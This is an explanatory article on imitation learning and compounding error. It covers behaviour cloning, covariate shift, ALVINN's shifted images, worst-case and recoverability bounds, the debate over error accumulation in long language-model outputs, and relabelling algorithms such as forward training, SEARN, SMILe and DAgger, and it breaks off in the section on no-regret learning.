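# Training AI models on supervisor labels for their own outputs, and how errors compound

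## Copying a supervisor, and the states a model creates for itself

In imitation learning, a model learns a task by copying a supervisor that can already do it. The supervisor may be a person, a hand-written program or a stronger model. Engineers use the method to train robots, vehicles and game characters, and developers of language models use it when they fine-tune a chatbot on well-written answers. The method suits tasks for which nobody can write down the rules or a good scoring formula, and tasks where learning by trial and error would be dangerous.

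Driving a van and writing text both take a long series of outputs, and each output changes the model's next input. The model's mistakes therefore become part of its input. If the supervisor never made those mistakes, the training data contain no example of what to do after them.

### Five terms

The same five terms describe a network that steers a van from a camera image and a language model that solves a mathematics problem by writing out its steps one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

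| Term | Meaning | Steering a van | Writing out a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Everything the model reads before its next output | The current camera image | The problem and the working so far |
| Label | The supervisor's answer to "what should be done here?" | The steering direction a human driver would choose | The next token a stronger model would write |
| Demonstration | A complete run by the supervisor, with a record of every step | A person drives the whole road | The stronger model's full solution |
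| Rollout | A run in which the model acts on its own outputs | The network drives the road | The model's own solution, from first token to last |
| Horizon (T) | The number of steps in a run | The number of steering decisions | The number of tokens |

Research papers also call the supervisor an expert or teacher, and the model a learner, student or policy. Horizons can be long. For example, a network that processes 25 images a second makes about 2,250 steering decisions while driving half a mile at 20 miles per hour.

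### Behaviour cloning, and the assumption it breaks

The simplest way to copy a supervisor is behaviour cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning on demonstrations. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, sets out the steps. The developer collects demonstrations and cuts them into $M$ separate pairs, each holding a state $s_j$ and the action $a_j$ that the supervisor took there. A program shuffles the pairs and adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the average loss

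$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell\big(a_j, f(s_j,\theta)\big),$$

where $f$ is the model's output and $\ell$ measures how far it lies from the supervisor's action. For a steering angle, $\ell$ is usually the squared difference between the two angles. For a choice from a finite list, such as the next token, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the supervisor's choice. The same recipe would train a classifier of photographs.

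Training a model to copy a supervisor's labels is sound for classifying photographs, because mistaking a cat for a fox doesn't change the next photograph. Statistical learning theory commonly assumes that the training examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and that the inputs the model receives in use come from that distribution too. But if a network driving a van steers slightly too far right, the next image it receives shows the road from slightly right of centre.

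Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, express the difference in a way that most later work has kept. Write $\pi$ for the model, $\pi^*$ for the supervisor, and $d_\pi$ for the distribution of states that $\pi$ meets, on average, over a run of $T$ steps. Let $\ell(s,\pi)$ now stand for the model's disagreement with the supervisor in state $s$. Behaviour cloning minimises

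$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi^*}}[\ell(s,\pi)], \quad\text{but performance in use depends on}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi}}[\ell(s,\pi)].$$

The second problem differs from the first only in a subscript, but it is much harder because the model now appears in it twice. Changing the parameters changes both the model's answers and the states in which it gives them. If we don't know how the environment works, we can't calculate $d_\pi$ beforehand and can only sample from it by running the model. Fifteen years later, *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) uses the same two distributions for agents built on language models.

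The gap between $d_{\pi^*}$ and $d_\pi$ is usually called covariate shift. Santana lists several possible causes: a network too small to reproduce the supervisor's decisions, too few demonstrations, noisy sensors, delays in the controls, and an environment that responds differently to the same action. Human demonstrators also hesitate and overshoot turns. After the first deviation, the model is in a state that its training covered thinly or not at all. A second error is more likely there, and it can take the model to an even less familiar state. This process is called compounding error, and in the worst case the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the horizon.

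The same thing happens in text generation. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a student model that makes an early mistake its teacher never makes and then moves ever farther from the states it saw in training. The problem is worst on long sequences. Researchers on text generation call it exposure bias. It can arise even within a single robot movement, because some robot models write each motor command as a string of tokens. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that such a model may be trained to continue correct beginnings of the string, but in use it must continue beginnings it generated itself.

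A low error on held-out demonstrations gives no protection, because those states come from the supervisor as well.

### ALVINN

Dean Pomerleau, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, anticipated this problem in the late 1980s when he built ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) to steer a converted Chevrolet van. The 1988 version trained on 1,200 computer-generated images of roads, seen from many positions and angles, instead of copying a human driver. It then drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus. Pomerleau already planned to train the network on real images while a person drove, but he warned in his paper *ALVINN* that it would need examples of returning to the road centre after a mistake as well as examples of accurate driving.

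The synthetic pictures took about six hours of computing to produce, and multilane or off-road driving would have needed a far more elaborate picture generator, so Pomerleau switched to learning from a human driver. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990) describes the new scheme, in which the network trains on live camera images labelled with the person's current steering direction. The predicted difficulty arose because a competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the camera records the road only from there. When the network drives and drifts a metre to one side, it receives an image unlike any in its training data.

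In *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*, a later book chapter, Pomerleau explains why the project rejected having the driver swerve on purpose. The network would learn to swerve off the road as well as back onto it, unless someone switched learning off whenever the car was leaving the road and on again whenever it was returning. The driver would also have to swerve in many different settings, which would take a long time and be dangerous in traffic.

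Pomerleau created the missing states in software instead. A program turned each camera image into 14 more, in which the van appeared to be elsewhere on the road. In the version Pomerleau published in 1991, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, the program shifted the view seven times to each side in steps of 25 centimetres. The 1990 version combined random shifts of up to 1.25 metres with rotations of up to six degrees.

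Each new image needed a new label, since the driver's steering was right only for the driver's position. The program assumed that the correct action from a displaced position was the one that would bring the van to the point the driver was already heading for, a fixed distance $l$ ahead. If driving straight on for that distance would leave the van $d$ metres from the target point, the required arc has radius

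$$r = \frac{l^2 + d^2}{2d}.$$

If a van is one metre to the side of its line and its target is 30 metres ahead, that gives a gentle curve with a radius of about 450 metres.

After about five minutes of training on examples from a person driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could drive at up to 20, the van's top speed. It drove on a dirt track, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway, for up to half a mile at a time.

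Invented states help to the extent that they resemble the states the model will actually meet. Pomerleau's chapter gives an example. Shifting an image leaves a blank strip at the edge, where the camera never saw the ground. The first version of the software filled the strip with the nearest visible ground, which smeared the lane markings sideways. The length of the smear correlated with the correct steering direction, so the network learned to rely on it and drove poorly on real roads, where the images had no smears. A more realistic way of filling the strip cut the average steering error on 100 real test images from 3.5 output units to 2.2.

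The trick also covers only the displacements that the programmer thought to include. And it relies on geometry to produce both the altered image and the altered label, while no comparable formula gives the right next sentence after a wrong line of algebra.

Another remedy is to collect more demonstrations, but Ross and colleagues found that this didn't help in two video games. In a kart-racing game, where a person supplied the steering, the cloned model fell off the track as often after training on many laps as on few, because the laps were nearly all alike. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the supervisor was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The cloned model often got stuck against obstacles, and more demonstrations didn't teach it to get free because the planner always jumped from a good distance and never got stuck itself.

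### Three kinds of training data

*PredActor* (2026), a paper on controlling humanoid robots, separates three choices that are easy to confuse: who visits the state, who supplies the label, and whether the sample is added to the stored training data. The first two are enough to distinguish the main kinds of data.

Demonstrations are supervisor labels on states that the supervisor itself reached. For example, a person drives while a camera records, or a stronger language model writes solutions and a weaker one trains on them.

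**Supervisor labels on model states.** In relabelling, the model runs first, and the supervisor then says what the model should have done at each step. For example, a driver might watch a recording of the network drifting towards the verge and give the right steering direction for every frame. For text, the stronger model reads what the weaker one wrote and gives its own next-token probabilities at each position.

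A model can be trained on its own outputs with no new label from a supervisor. Thinking Machines Lab did this when it trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on internal company documents. Such training tends to make a model worse at following instructions, so the lab had the original Qwen3-8B answer a broad set of chat prompts and mixed those answers into the data. This is a reasonable way to preserve behaviour the model already has, but it cannot correct the model's mistakes, because any wrong answers become training targets too.

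The theory of compounding error applies to the two kinds that have a supervisor's label, because it measures every mistake against what the supervisor would have done.

Real systems do not always fit these categories. ALVINN's shifted images showed positions that neither the driver nor the network had occupied, and their labels were computed from the driver's steering. In *PredActor*, the model runs until it reaches some state, and a teacher then continues from that state in a separate run, so only the starting state comes from the model.

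### Why one round of labels is not enough

Suppose a network leaves the road at the first bend, and a driver labels every frame of that rollout. After retraining, the network may get round the first bend and reach the second, for which the rollout supplied no labels, or it may turn too sharply and drift towards the opposite edge of the road. The driver labelled states from $d_{\pi_1}$, the distribution of states the old model visits, but the new model, $\pi_2$, visits states from $d_{\pi_2}$.

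The same thing happens in a written solution. Once a model stops applying the operations in the wrong order, it now reaches the arithmetic with a correct set-up and makes a mistake there that no label has yet covered.

Ross and colleagues suggest that the early rounds of their *Mario* experiment contained a lot of data from Mario stuck in one place. Labels for that spot can help the model learn to get past it, but they contain no information about the rest of the level. The researchers' remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, repeats the cycle of running, labelling and retraining while keeping all the earlier data. In the kart game, with about one lap of new labels per round, the model almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never fell after fifteen.

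### Labels and rewards

A label specifies what the model should do in a state, whereas a reward only scores what the model did. Santana uses this difference to divide the field into reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards, and imitation learning, which trains on a supervisor's actions.

The difference matters most in long runs. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a model answers a mathematics question with "21" and a grader marks it wrong. The grade doesn't show whether the model took the operations in the wrong order or made an arithmetic mistake, and a longer solution would get no more feedback than a short one. The company compares this to learning chess without a coach, with only the result of each game as feedback. Training on demonstrations is closer to watching a grandmaster play excellent moves from positions a novice will rarely reach.

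Rewards have two advantages over demonstrations. They score the model's own runs, so the feedback always concerns states that the model actually reaches. They are also easier to supply, since a grader who can check an answer doesn't need to know how to produce it. Relabelling has only the first advantage, because the supervisor has to know what to do in whatever unusual state the model has reached.

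In on-policy distillation, a stronger model (the teacher) grades each token that a weaker one (the student) has written. Researchers often call these grades rewards. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as "a dense reward signal", and Thinking Machines Lab even passes them through reinforcement-learning code, using only the probability that the teacher gives to the token the student wrote. A single grade of this kind is just a score. But the average penalty over the student's own texts falls to zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The grades therefore act as labels, in the sense that they train the student towards what the teacher would write in each state, whether or not the final answer is correct.

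## How a small error rate grows over a long run

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that, in the worst case, compounding error grows with the square of the length of the run. Suppose a model disagrees with its supervisor in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states that the supervisor visits. Over $T$ steps, the model can do worse than the supervisor by as much as $T^2\epsilon$. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, this limit would be $T\epsilon$.

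### Where the square comes from

Each step has a penalty between 0 and 1, where 0 means that nothing went wrong. The expected total penalty for a run is $J(\pi)$ under the model and $J(\pi^*)$ under the supervisor. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the model would act differently from the supervisor in the state the supervisor has reached at step $t$. The error rate $\epsilon$ is the average of $\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_T$. To keep the argument short, we assume that the supervisor always acts the same way in the same state.

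If the supervisor and the model each run a copy of the task with the same starting state and the same random draws, both copies pass through the same states until the model first disagrees with the supervisor. A first disagreement at step $t$ therefore happens in a state that the supervisor also reached, so its probability is at most $\epsilon_t$.

After the split we know nothing about the model's behaviour, because $\epsilon$ covers only the supervisor's states. The proof therefore assumes the worst: the model pays 1 at step $t$ and at every later step, $T-t+1$ steps in all, while the supervisor pays nothing. Adding up over every possible time of the first disagreement gives

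$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\;=\;T^2\epsilon.$$

One factor of $T$ counts the chances to slip, and the other counts the steps that a slip can spoil.

A run of $T$ decisions can't contain more than $T$ extra mistakes, so Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give the bound as the smaller of $T$ and $T^2\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate. The two are equal at $T=1/\epsilon$, and for longer runs the theorem guarantees nothing. For a network that makes 2,250 steering decisions in half a mile, the theorem guarantees less than one expected mistake only if the error rate is below about one in five million. If mistakes didn't spread, an error rate below one in 2,250 would be enough.

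When the error rate is the same at every step, the first sum above is $\epsilon T(T+1)/2$, or about half of $T^2\epsilon$. *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL* (Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal, 2025), a set of notes on a lecture by Bagnell, gives $\epsilon T(T-1)/2$ because it counts only the steps after the mistake. A model reaches the full $T^2\epsilon$ only if its errors come early.

Suppose a van drives for $T$ steps, and at the first step it either stays on the road or goes into a ditch, where it remains for the whole run. Each step on the road costs 0, and each step in the ditch costs 1. The supervisor always stays on the road. The model drives into the ditch with probability $T\epsilon$ and otherwise matches the supervisor. Its error rate averaged over the $T$ states on the supervisor's route is $\epsilon$, but its expected cost is $T\epsilon\times T=T^2\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and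 $T=100$, the model drives into the ditch on every run, although it agrees with the supervisor in 99 of those 100 states.

Ross and Bagnell's own example behaves in the same way. Rajaraman and colleagues fairly object that the example shows a bad model can exist, but not that training would ever produce one. Behaviour cloning matches the demonstrator's performance on that example after a single demonstration.

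Rajaraman and colleagues went on to construct tasks on which every learning method does badly. In these tasks, the model can meet states that never came up during training, where it can only guess. It first meets such a state at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$, and it then has a fixed chance of failing for the rest of the run. With $|S|$ possible states, $N$ demonstrations and runs of $T$ steps, the expected loss is at least of order $|S|T^2/N$. Behaviour cloning achieves the same order when the supervisor is deterministic. So without further assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee a loss that grows more slowly than the square of the run's length, although later work has found conditions under which cloning does much better.

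### A worked example with a 1% error rate

Let $\epsilon=0.01$ at every step and count mistakes. The total depends on what a mistake does to the steps after it.

If it does nothing, the expected number is $T\epsilon$, which is 1 mistake in 100 steps.

If the first mistake is never undone, step $t$ is wrong whenever the model has slipped at least once by then. The probability of that is $1-(1-\epsilon)^t$, so the expected number of wrong steps is

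$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[1-(1-\epsilon)^t\big]\;=\;T-\frac{(1-\epsilon)\big(1-(1-\epsilon)^T\big)}{\epsilon}.$$

For 10 steps this gives about 0.53, and for 100 steps about 37.

Kääriäinen published an intermediate case in 2006, which Ross and colleagues cite as proof that quadratic growth really occurs. A model learns to predict the next item of a sequence from the previous correct item, and in use it receives its own previous prediction instead. Suppose the correct sequence is a row of identical bits and the model copies the last bit it saw, except that with probability $\epsilon$ it writes the opposite. One slip makes all the following bits wrong, until another slip happens to flip them back. Bit $t$ is wrong if the number of slips so far is odd, which has probability $\tfrac12\big[1-(1-2\epsilon)^t\big]$. Summing over the run gives Kääriäinen's formula:

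$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon}+\frac12.$$

At $T=100$ that is about 29 mistakes, from a model that is right 99% of the time when it sees the correct previous bit.

| Steps | Mistakes don't affect later steps | The next mistake flips things back | The first mistake is never undone | Smaller of $T$ and $T^2\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 29 | 37 | 100 |
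| 1,000 | 10 | 476 | 901 | 1,000 |

Growth is close to quadratic only while a first mistake is still unlikely. As long as $t\epsilon$ is small, $1-(1-\epsilon)^t$ is close to $t\epsilon$, and the sum is close to $\epsilon T^2/2$. Growth in Kääriäinen's model is also close to quadratic at first, because a second mistake is rare in a short run.

The curve bends at around $1/\epsilon$ steps, here 100, because by then most runs have gone wrong, and a run that has gone wrong can add at most one mistake per step. If the first mistake is never undone, going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the total number of mistakes by 70, going from 100 to 1,000 multiplies it by 24, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 multiplies it by only 11. The share of wrong steps levels off, approaching 100% in this case and 50% in Kääriäinen's.

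Using the total number of steps in a run as $T$ can overstate the danger. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, recommends treating $T$ as the time over which one mistake can have an effect. For example, a robot arm might pack ten items, taking ten steps for each and returning to the same starting position after every item. A slip can then affect only the current item. Even if the arm never recovers from a slip within an item, the expected number of wrong steps is 0.53 per item, or about 5 over the 100 steps, compared with 37 if slips carried over from one item to the next.

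### Recoverability

How much a slip costs also depends on whether anyone could repair it. Ross and colleagues define this with a thought experiment in which the model takes one wrong step and the supervisor then controls the rest of the run. Let $Q_t(s,a)$ be the expected cost from step $t$ onwards if the first action is $a$ and the supervisor chooses all later ones. The task has recoverability $u$ if, for every action $a$,

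$$Q_t(s,a)-Q_t(s,\pi^*(s))\;\le\;u.$$

A small $u$ means that the supervisor can easily correct a mistake. Duisterhof and colleagues compare a walker on a wide, flat field with one on a narrow mountain ridge. Both may misstep 10% of the time, but only the walker in the field can recover by taking another step.

Recoverability gives a second bound, and its proof works like a relay. Let $J_k$ be the expected cost of a run in which the model takes the first $k$ steps and the supervisor takes the rest. Then $J_0$ is the supervisor's cost, $J_T$ is the model's, and the gap between them splits into $T$ pieces:

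$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\;=\;\sum_{k=1}^{T}\big(J_k-J_{k-1}\big).$$

The runs behind $J_k$ and $J_{k-1}$ differ only in who takes step $k$. The model has taken every step before it, so the state at that point is one that the model itself reached. The supervisor takes every step after it. If the two would have acted alike at step $k$, the difference is zero, and otherwise it is at most $u$. Writing $\epsilon_{\text{own}}$ for the model's average error rate on its own states, we get

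$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\;\le\;u\,T\,\epsilon_{\text{own}}.$$

Most papers write this bound as $uT\epsilon$, but its error rate is $\epsilon_{\text{own}}$, measured in the states the model itself reaches, while the $T^2\epsilon$ bound uses the error rate in the supervisor's states. The two rates can differ widely. The model whose first mistake is never undone errs in 1% of the supervisor's states, but over 100 steps it errs in 37% of its own. A cloned model can therefore do badly even on a task where mistakes are easy to correct. Human drivers easily correct small steering errors, yet ALVINN still needed its off-centre images. Relabelling methods such as forward training and DAgger are designed to reduce $\epsilon_{\text{own}}$.

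Suppose a model trained on supervisor labels for its own outputs errs in 1% of the states it reaches over a run of 100 steps, and each step adds at most 1 to the loss. The expected extra loss is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most loss a single error can add if the supervisor takes over afterward, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\epsilon$ is the error rate. If the supervisor can recover from any error within three steps, $u$ is at most 3 and the bound is $3\times100\times0.01=3$. This bound grows in proportion to the length of the run, reaching 30 for 1,000 steps. If the supervisor can't recover from an error, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound for the 100-step run is $100\times100\times0.01=100$, the same as $T^2\epsilon$.

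Where slips are final, relabelling does not improve the bound, because once the walker has fallen off the ridge, the supervisor has no useful label to give. Rajaraman and colleagues' lower bound makes this rigorous, since it holds even if the learner can ask the supervisor for the right action during $N$ runs of its own. Extra labels might still help in practice if they make the model more accurate just before the edge, but the guarantee then depends on a very low error rate, not on the ability to recover.

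The size of $u$ depends on what we count as a loss. If the only aim is to match the supervisor's actions, $u$ is at most 1, because the supervisor takes over after one wrong step and there are no more disagreements to count. If the aim is to stay on the ridge, the same wrong step can make the whole run fail. Ross and colleagues also show that $u$ stays small in runs of any length if the supervisor, taking over after a mistake, soon returns to the states it would have visited without the mistake.

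Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) object in *How to Guide Your Learner* that $u$ is very sensitive to rare cases, since the inequality has to hold in every state. One unguarded bridge on an otherwise safe route is enough to raise $u$ to the order of $T$. The relay argument adds up the loss from a slip at each step separately, so it gives a tighter bound than its last line, which uses $u$ for every step. If the model errs with probability 0.01 at each of 100 steps, and a slip causes a loss of at most 100 at the one step on the bridge and at most 3 at every other step, the sum is at most $99\times0.01\times3+0.01\times100$, or about 4. The formula $uT\epsilon$ gives 100 for the same route.

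### A worst case, not a forecast

Ross and Bagnell's theorem gives a worst-case bound that covers every task and every model with a given error rate, including models designed to fail. A particular model's mistakes may therefore not quadruple when the length of a run doubles. The proof counts every step after the model's first disagreement with the supervisor as a mistake, because the theorem makes no assumption about what the model does from then on. A real model may generalise well enough to act sensibly in a state it has never seen.

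Disagreement isn't always a mistake, either. If a driver passes a tree on the left and the model passes it on the right, the loss counts an error, although both may be safe. With continuous steering angles, the model almost never matches the driver exactly, so the theorem in this form is useful only if the angles are grouped into a few classes. Bagnell's explanation uses two, "steer left" and "steer right".

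The kart-racing game is a practical example of errors leading to more errors. Bagnell adds that a simple linear model was adequate for the steering task and that its errors on held-out demonstrations were close to its training errors, so ordinary overfitting is unlikely to explain the falls. But the game doesn't show that errors grow with the square of the run's length, which would require counting falls over courses of different lengths. The worst case also assumes that the learner never recovers from a mistake, whereas the kart fell three or four times a lap, so the game evidently continued after each fall.

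### Must long text fail?

A popular argument against language models uses similar arithmetic. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that every token carries some probability $e$ of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, so that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. His slide, according to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*, includes the condition "assuming independence of errors". In a 2024 interview he called this a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

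Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of a correct answer falls to one half at a length of roughly $\log 2/e$ tokens, where $e$ is the error rate per token. That is about 70 tokens at an error rate of 1% and 700 at 0.1%. Halving the error rate only doubles the length, so a 10,000-token answer would need an error rate of about one in 14,000 to have an even chance of being correct.

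The formula gives the probability that a run contains no mistakes. This probability doesn't measure compounding, because it is the same whether a mistake spoils only its own step or every later step too. With a 1% error rate and 1,000 steps, it is about one in 23,000 either way, but the expected number of wrong steps is 10 if mistakes stay isolated and 901 if they spoil everything after them. The harm from a given number of mistakes also depends on the task, since an essay with ten clumsy words in a thousand is still usable but a program with ten wrong characters may not run.

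Independence isn't really the weak point. Let $e_t$ be the probability that token $t$ makes a correct answer impossible, given that the text before it still allowed one. The probability of a correct answer is then exactly

$$(1-e_1)(1-e_2)\cdots(1-e_n),$$

however the errors depend on one another. The product is bound to shrink towards zero if every $e_t$ stays above some fixed positive level, and nothing in the way a model writes forces that. Many tokens in a long solution finish a word or copy a number from the line above. If only 10 tokens out of 1,000 involve a real decision and the model gets each of those wrong 1% of the time, it succeeds in 90% of its attempts. Applying the 1% to all 1,000 tokens gives 0.004%. As a proof that long text must fail, the argument doesn't work.

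*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) analyses a model that writes out $T$ reasoning steps and always picks the most probable token. The paper measures the loss at each step when the earlier steps are correct, and proves that the loss on the final answer is at most the sum of those losses multiplied by a factor that doesn't depend on $T$. It also constructs a task in which every error reaches the final answer, so the final loss grows in line with that sum.

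In the simplest version, each of the $T$ steps goes wrong with probability $p$ and no error is ever undone. The answer is then wrong with probability $1-(1-p)^T$, which is at most $Tp$. Errors also persist in Ross and Bagnell's worst case, where the bound grows with $T^2$ because one early error can add up to $T$ to the loss. Here the grader scores only the answer, so a failed run adds 1 to the loss and the bound grows linearly.

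However, errors in text are often reversible. A model can correct a wrong line of algebra further down, in which case that line never made a correct answer impossible and shouldn't count towards $e$. Miranda suggests treating the text as either on track or off track, with some chance of returning to the track at each step. If that chance is zero, the first mistake is never undone. If it equals $\epsilon$, the result is Kääriäinen's example. If the text leaves the track with probability 1% per token and returns with probability 10%, it spends about one token in eleven off track in the long run, and this fraction is no higher for a longer text than for a moderately long one.

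Miranda expects recovery to matter most when a model works with a checker, such as the proof-checking language Lean, that rejects invalid steps so the model can try again. Miranda proposes to settle the question by measuring success at different lengths and checking whether $(1-e)^n$ or the curve with recovery fits better. This is the right kind of test because a per-token error rate measured on correct text doesn't show how often a model recovers from an error.

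## Collecting labels on the model's own states

The bound $uT\epsilon_{\text{own}}$ is useful only if training can lower the model's error rate in the states the model itself reaches. Between 2009 and 2014, researchers published several algorithms that try to do this by alternating between running a model and training one.

### A separate model for every step

Forward training, which Ross and Bagnell introduced in 2010, uses a different model for each step of the run. The state at step 5, for example, depends only on steps 1 to 4, so once the models for those steps are trained, the distribution of states at step 5 is fixed and ordinary supervised learning works there.

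Attia and Dayan (2018), in *Global overview of Imitation Learning*, give the procedure as pseudocode. At the start, the supervisor is responsible for all $T$ steps. Round $t$ then goes as follows:

1. Run the task several times. The models already trained take steps 1 to $t-1$, and the supervisor takes the rest.
2. From each run, save the state at step $t$ and the supervisor's action there.
3. Train model $t$ on these pairs and let it take step $t$ from now on.

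After $T$ rounds, models have replaced the supervisor at every step. Each model has been trained on the kind of states that occur when it is used, so the training error is a fair estimate of $\epsilon_{\text{own}}$, apart from sampling error.

This method requires a great deal of training for long runs. A half-mile drive with 2,250 steering decisions would need 2,250 networks, trained one after another. Each run supplies a label for only one network, so 100 labels per network would take 225,000 runs. Stopping training early doesn't help, because the supervisor would still have to drive the rest of the way. If runs have no fixed length, as with a chatbot's answers, it isn't clear how many networks to train.

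### Random mixtures of models

SEARN, a slightly older algorithm, avoids this problem by using the same decision rule at every step. Daumé, Langford and Marcu designed it in *Search-based Structured Prediction* (2009) for tasks such as tagging each word of a sentence with its part of speech. For tagging, the supervisor is a program that looks up the correct tags in the training data.

The current rule, $h$, starts out as the supervisor. In each round, SEARN runs $h$ on every training sentence. At each state along the way it tries every possible action, lets $h$ finish the sentence, and measures how much worse the result is than after the best action. A new classifier $h'$ trains on these costs, and the next rule is a mixture:

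$$h_{\text{new}}=\alpha h'+(1-\alpha)h.$$

At every step, a new random draw selects $h'$ with probability $\alpha$ and the old rule otherwise. The supervisor's share shrinks to $(1-\alpha)^n$ after $n$ rounds. After the last round, SEARN removes the supervisor and scales up the other shares so that they sum to 1.

The proof requires a tiny $\alpha$ because SEARN measures the cost of one new action followed by the old rule, which is accurate only for runs that call $h'$ at most once. The probability of two or more calls is at most about $(T\alpha)^2/2$. To keep the total added cost from such runs small, the theorem sets $\alpha=1/T^3$ and uses $2T^3\ln T$ rounds, which is about nine million for a run of 100 steps. Daumé and colleagues call these values pessimistic, and in practice they choose $\alpha$ and the stopping point by testing on separate data. Measuring the costs also takes a lot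 of computation. A 20-word sentence with ten possible tags per word requires 200 completions per round.

Ross and Bagnell's 2010 paper also contains SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning), which needs no costs. In each round, the supervisor labels the states that the current mixture reaches, and a new model trains on that round's labels. Model $j$ then gets a share of $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{j-1}$ in the mixture, taken from the supervisor's share. In theory, a task of $T$ steps requires on the order of $T^2\log T$ rounds, or roughly 46,000 for 100 steps, ignoring constants.

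SMILe's formula gives the oldest models the largest shares, and the oldest is a behaviour clone because only the supervisor acts in the first round. With $\alpha=0.1$ and 20 rounds, the clone chooses about 11% of the actions and the newest model about 1.5%. SEARN's formula favours newer models, but both methods can still pick a bad model at a critical moment. Ross and colleagues objected to mixtures for this reason and looked for a method that would produce a single, predictable model.

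### DAgger

DAgger keeps one model and trains it on every label collected so far. In the pseudocode below, $N$ is the number of rounds, $m$ is the number of runs per round, and the other symbols have their earlier meanings.

```
D ← empty dataset
π̂_1 ← any model
for i = 1 to N:
    carry out m runs of T steps; at each step,
        the supervisor π* acts with probability β_i,
        and otherwise the model π̂_i acts
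    D_i ← all pairs (s, π*(s)) for states s visited in these runs
    D ← D ∪ D_i
    π̂_(i+1) ← model trained on the whole of D
return the π̂_i that performs best in validation
```

In round $i$, the supervisor takes a share $\beta_i$ of the actions and the model takes the rest, but the supervisor labels every state. Setting $\beta_1=1$ makes the first round a set of ordinary demonstrations, so the choice of starting model doesn't matter. After that, the developer can drop $\beta$ to zero at once or let it decay, for example by halving it every round. An early model acting alone may spend whole runs in states that a better model would never visit, and occasional actions by the supervisor get it out of them.

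Suppose a robot takes eight steps down a corridor with three lanes. At each step it moves forward and either stays in its lane or shifts one lane left or right. The supervisor keeps to the middle lane and returns to it immediately from either side. The model is a table with one action per lane, and it goes straight in any lane for which it has no labels. Glare from two windows also interferes with the model's camera, so it always steers right at step 2 and left at step 5, however much it trains.

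In round 1 the supervisor drives ($\beta_1=1$) and provides eight labels, all "middle lane: straight". We then set $\beta$ to zero and run two rounds of relabelling. The table shows the lane at each step, with the model's mistakes in bold.

| Who drives | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor, round 1 | M | M | M | M | M | M | M | M | 0 |
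| $\hat\pi_2$, round 2 | M | **M** | **R** | **R** | R | M | M | M | 3 |
| $\hat\pi_3$, round 3 | M | **M** | R | M | **M** | **L** | **L** | **L** | 5 |
| $\hat\pi_4$, after round 3 | M | **M** | R | M | **M** | L | M | M | 2 |

In round 2, the glare sends the robot into the right-hand lane. The robot has no label for that lane, so it stays there until the second window happens to send it back. The supervisor labels all eight states, and three of the labels are "right lane: left". The dataset now has 16 labels.

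The new model, $\hat\pi_3$, returns to the middle lane immediately after the first window, so it is in the middle when it reaches the second. The second window sends it into the left-hand lane, where no earlier run had gone. It makes more mistakes than the previous model even though its table is better. Round 3 adds three labels of "left lane: right", and with 24 labels the model makes only the two mistakes that training can't remove.

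A positive $\beta$ could have made one round unnecessary. Suppose that the supervisor had acted at steps 1, 4, 6 and 7 in round 2. It would have moved the robot back to the middle at step 4, and the model would have moved it left at step 5, so one run would have produced labels for both side lanes.

### Why some round must produce a good model

DAgger's guarantee comes from online learning, the theory of making decisions round by round without knowing what the next round will bring. We can treat each round of DAgger as a move in a game. The learner commits to a model $\hat\pi_i$, and the environment replies with a loss function. If the supervisor never acts, this function is

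$$\ell_i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\hat\pi_i}}[\ell(s,\pi)],$$

which is the error rate that any model $\pi$ would have in the states that $\hat\pi_i$ has just visited.

After $N$ rounds, we compare the learner's average loss with that of the best fixed model in hindsight, meaning the one model that would have done best if the learner had played it in every round against the same loss functions. The difference is the average regret:

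$$\gamma_N=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)-\epsilon_N,\qquad \epsilon_N=\min_{\pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi).$$

A "no-regret" algorithm is one whose average regret tends to zero or below as the number of rounds grows.

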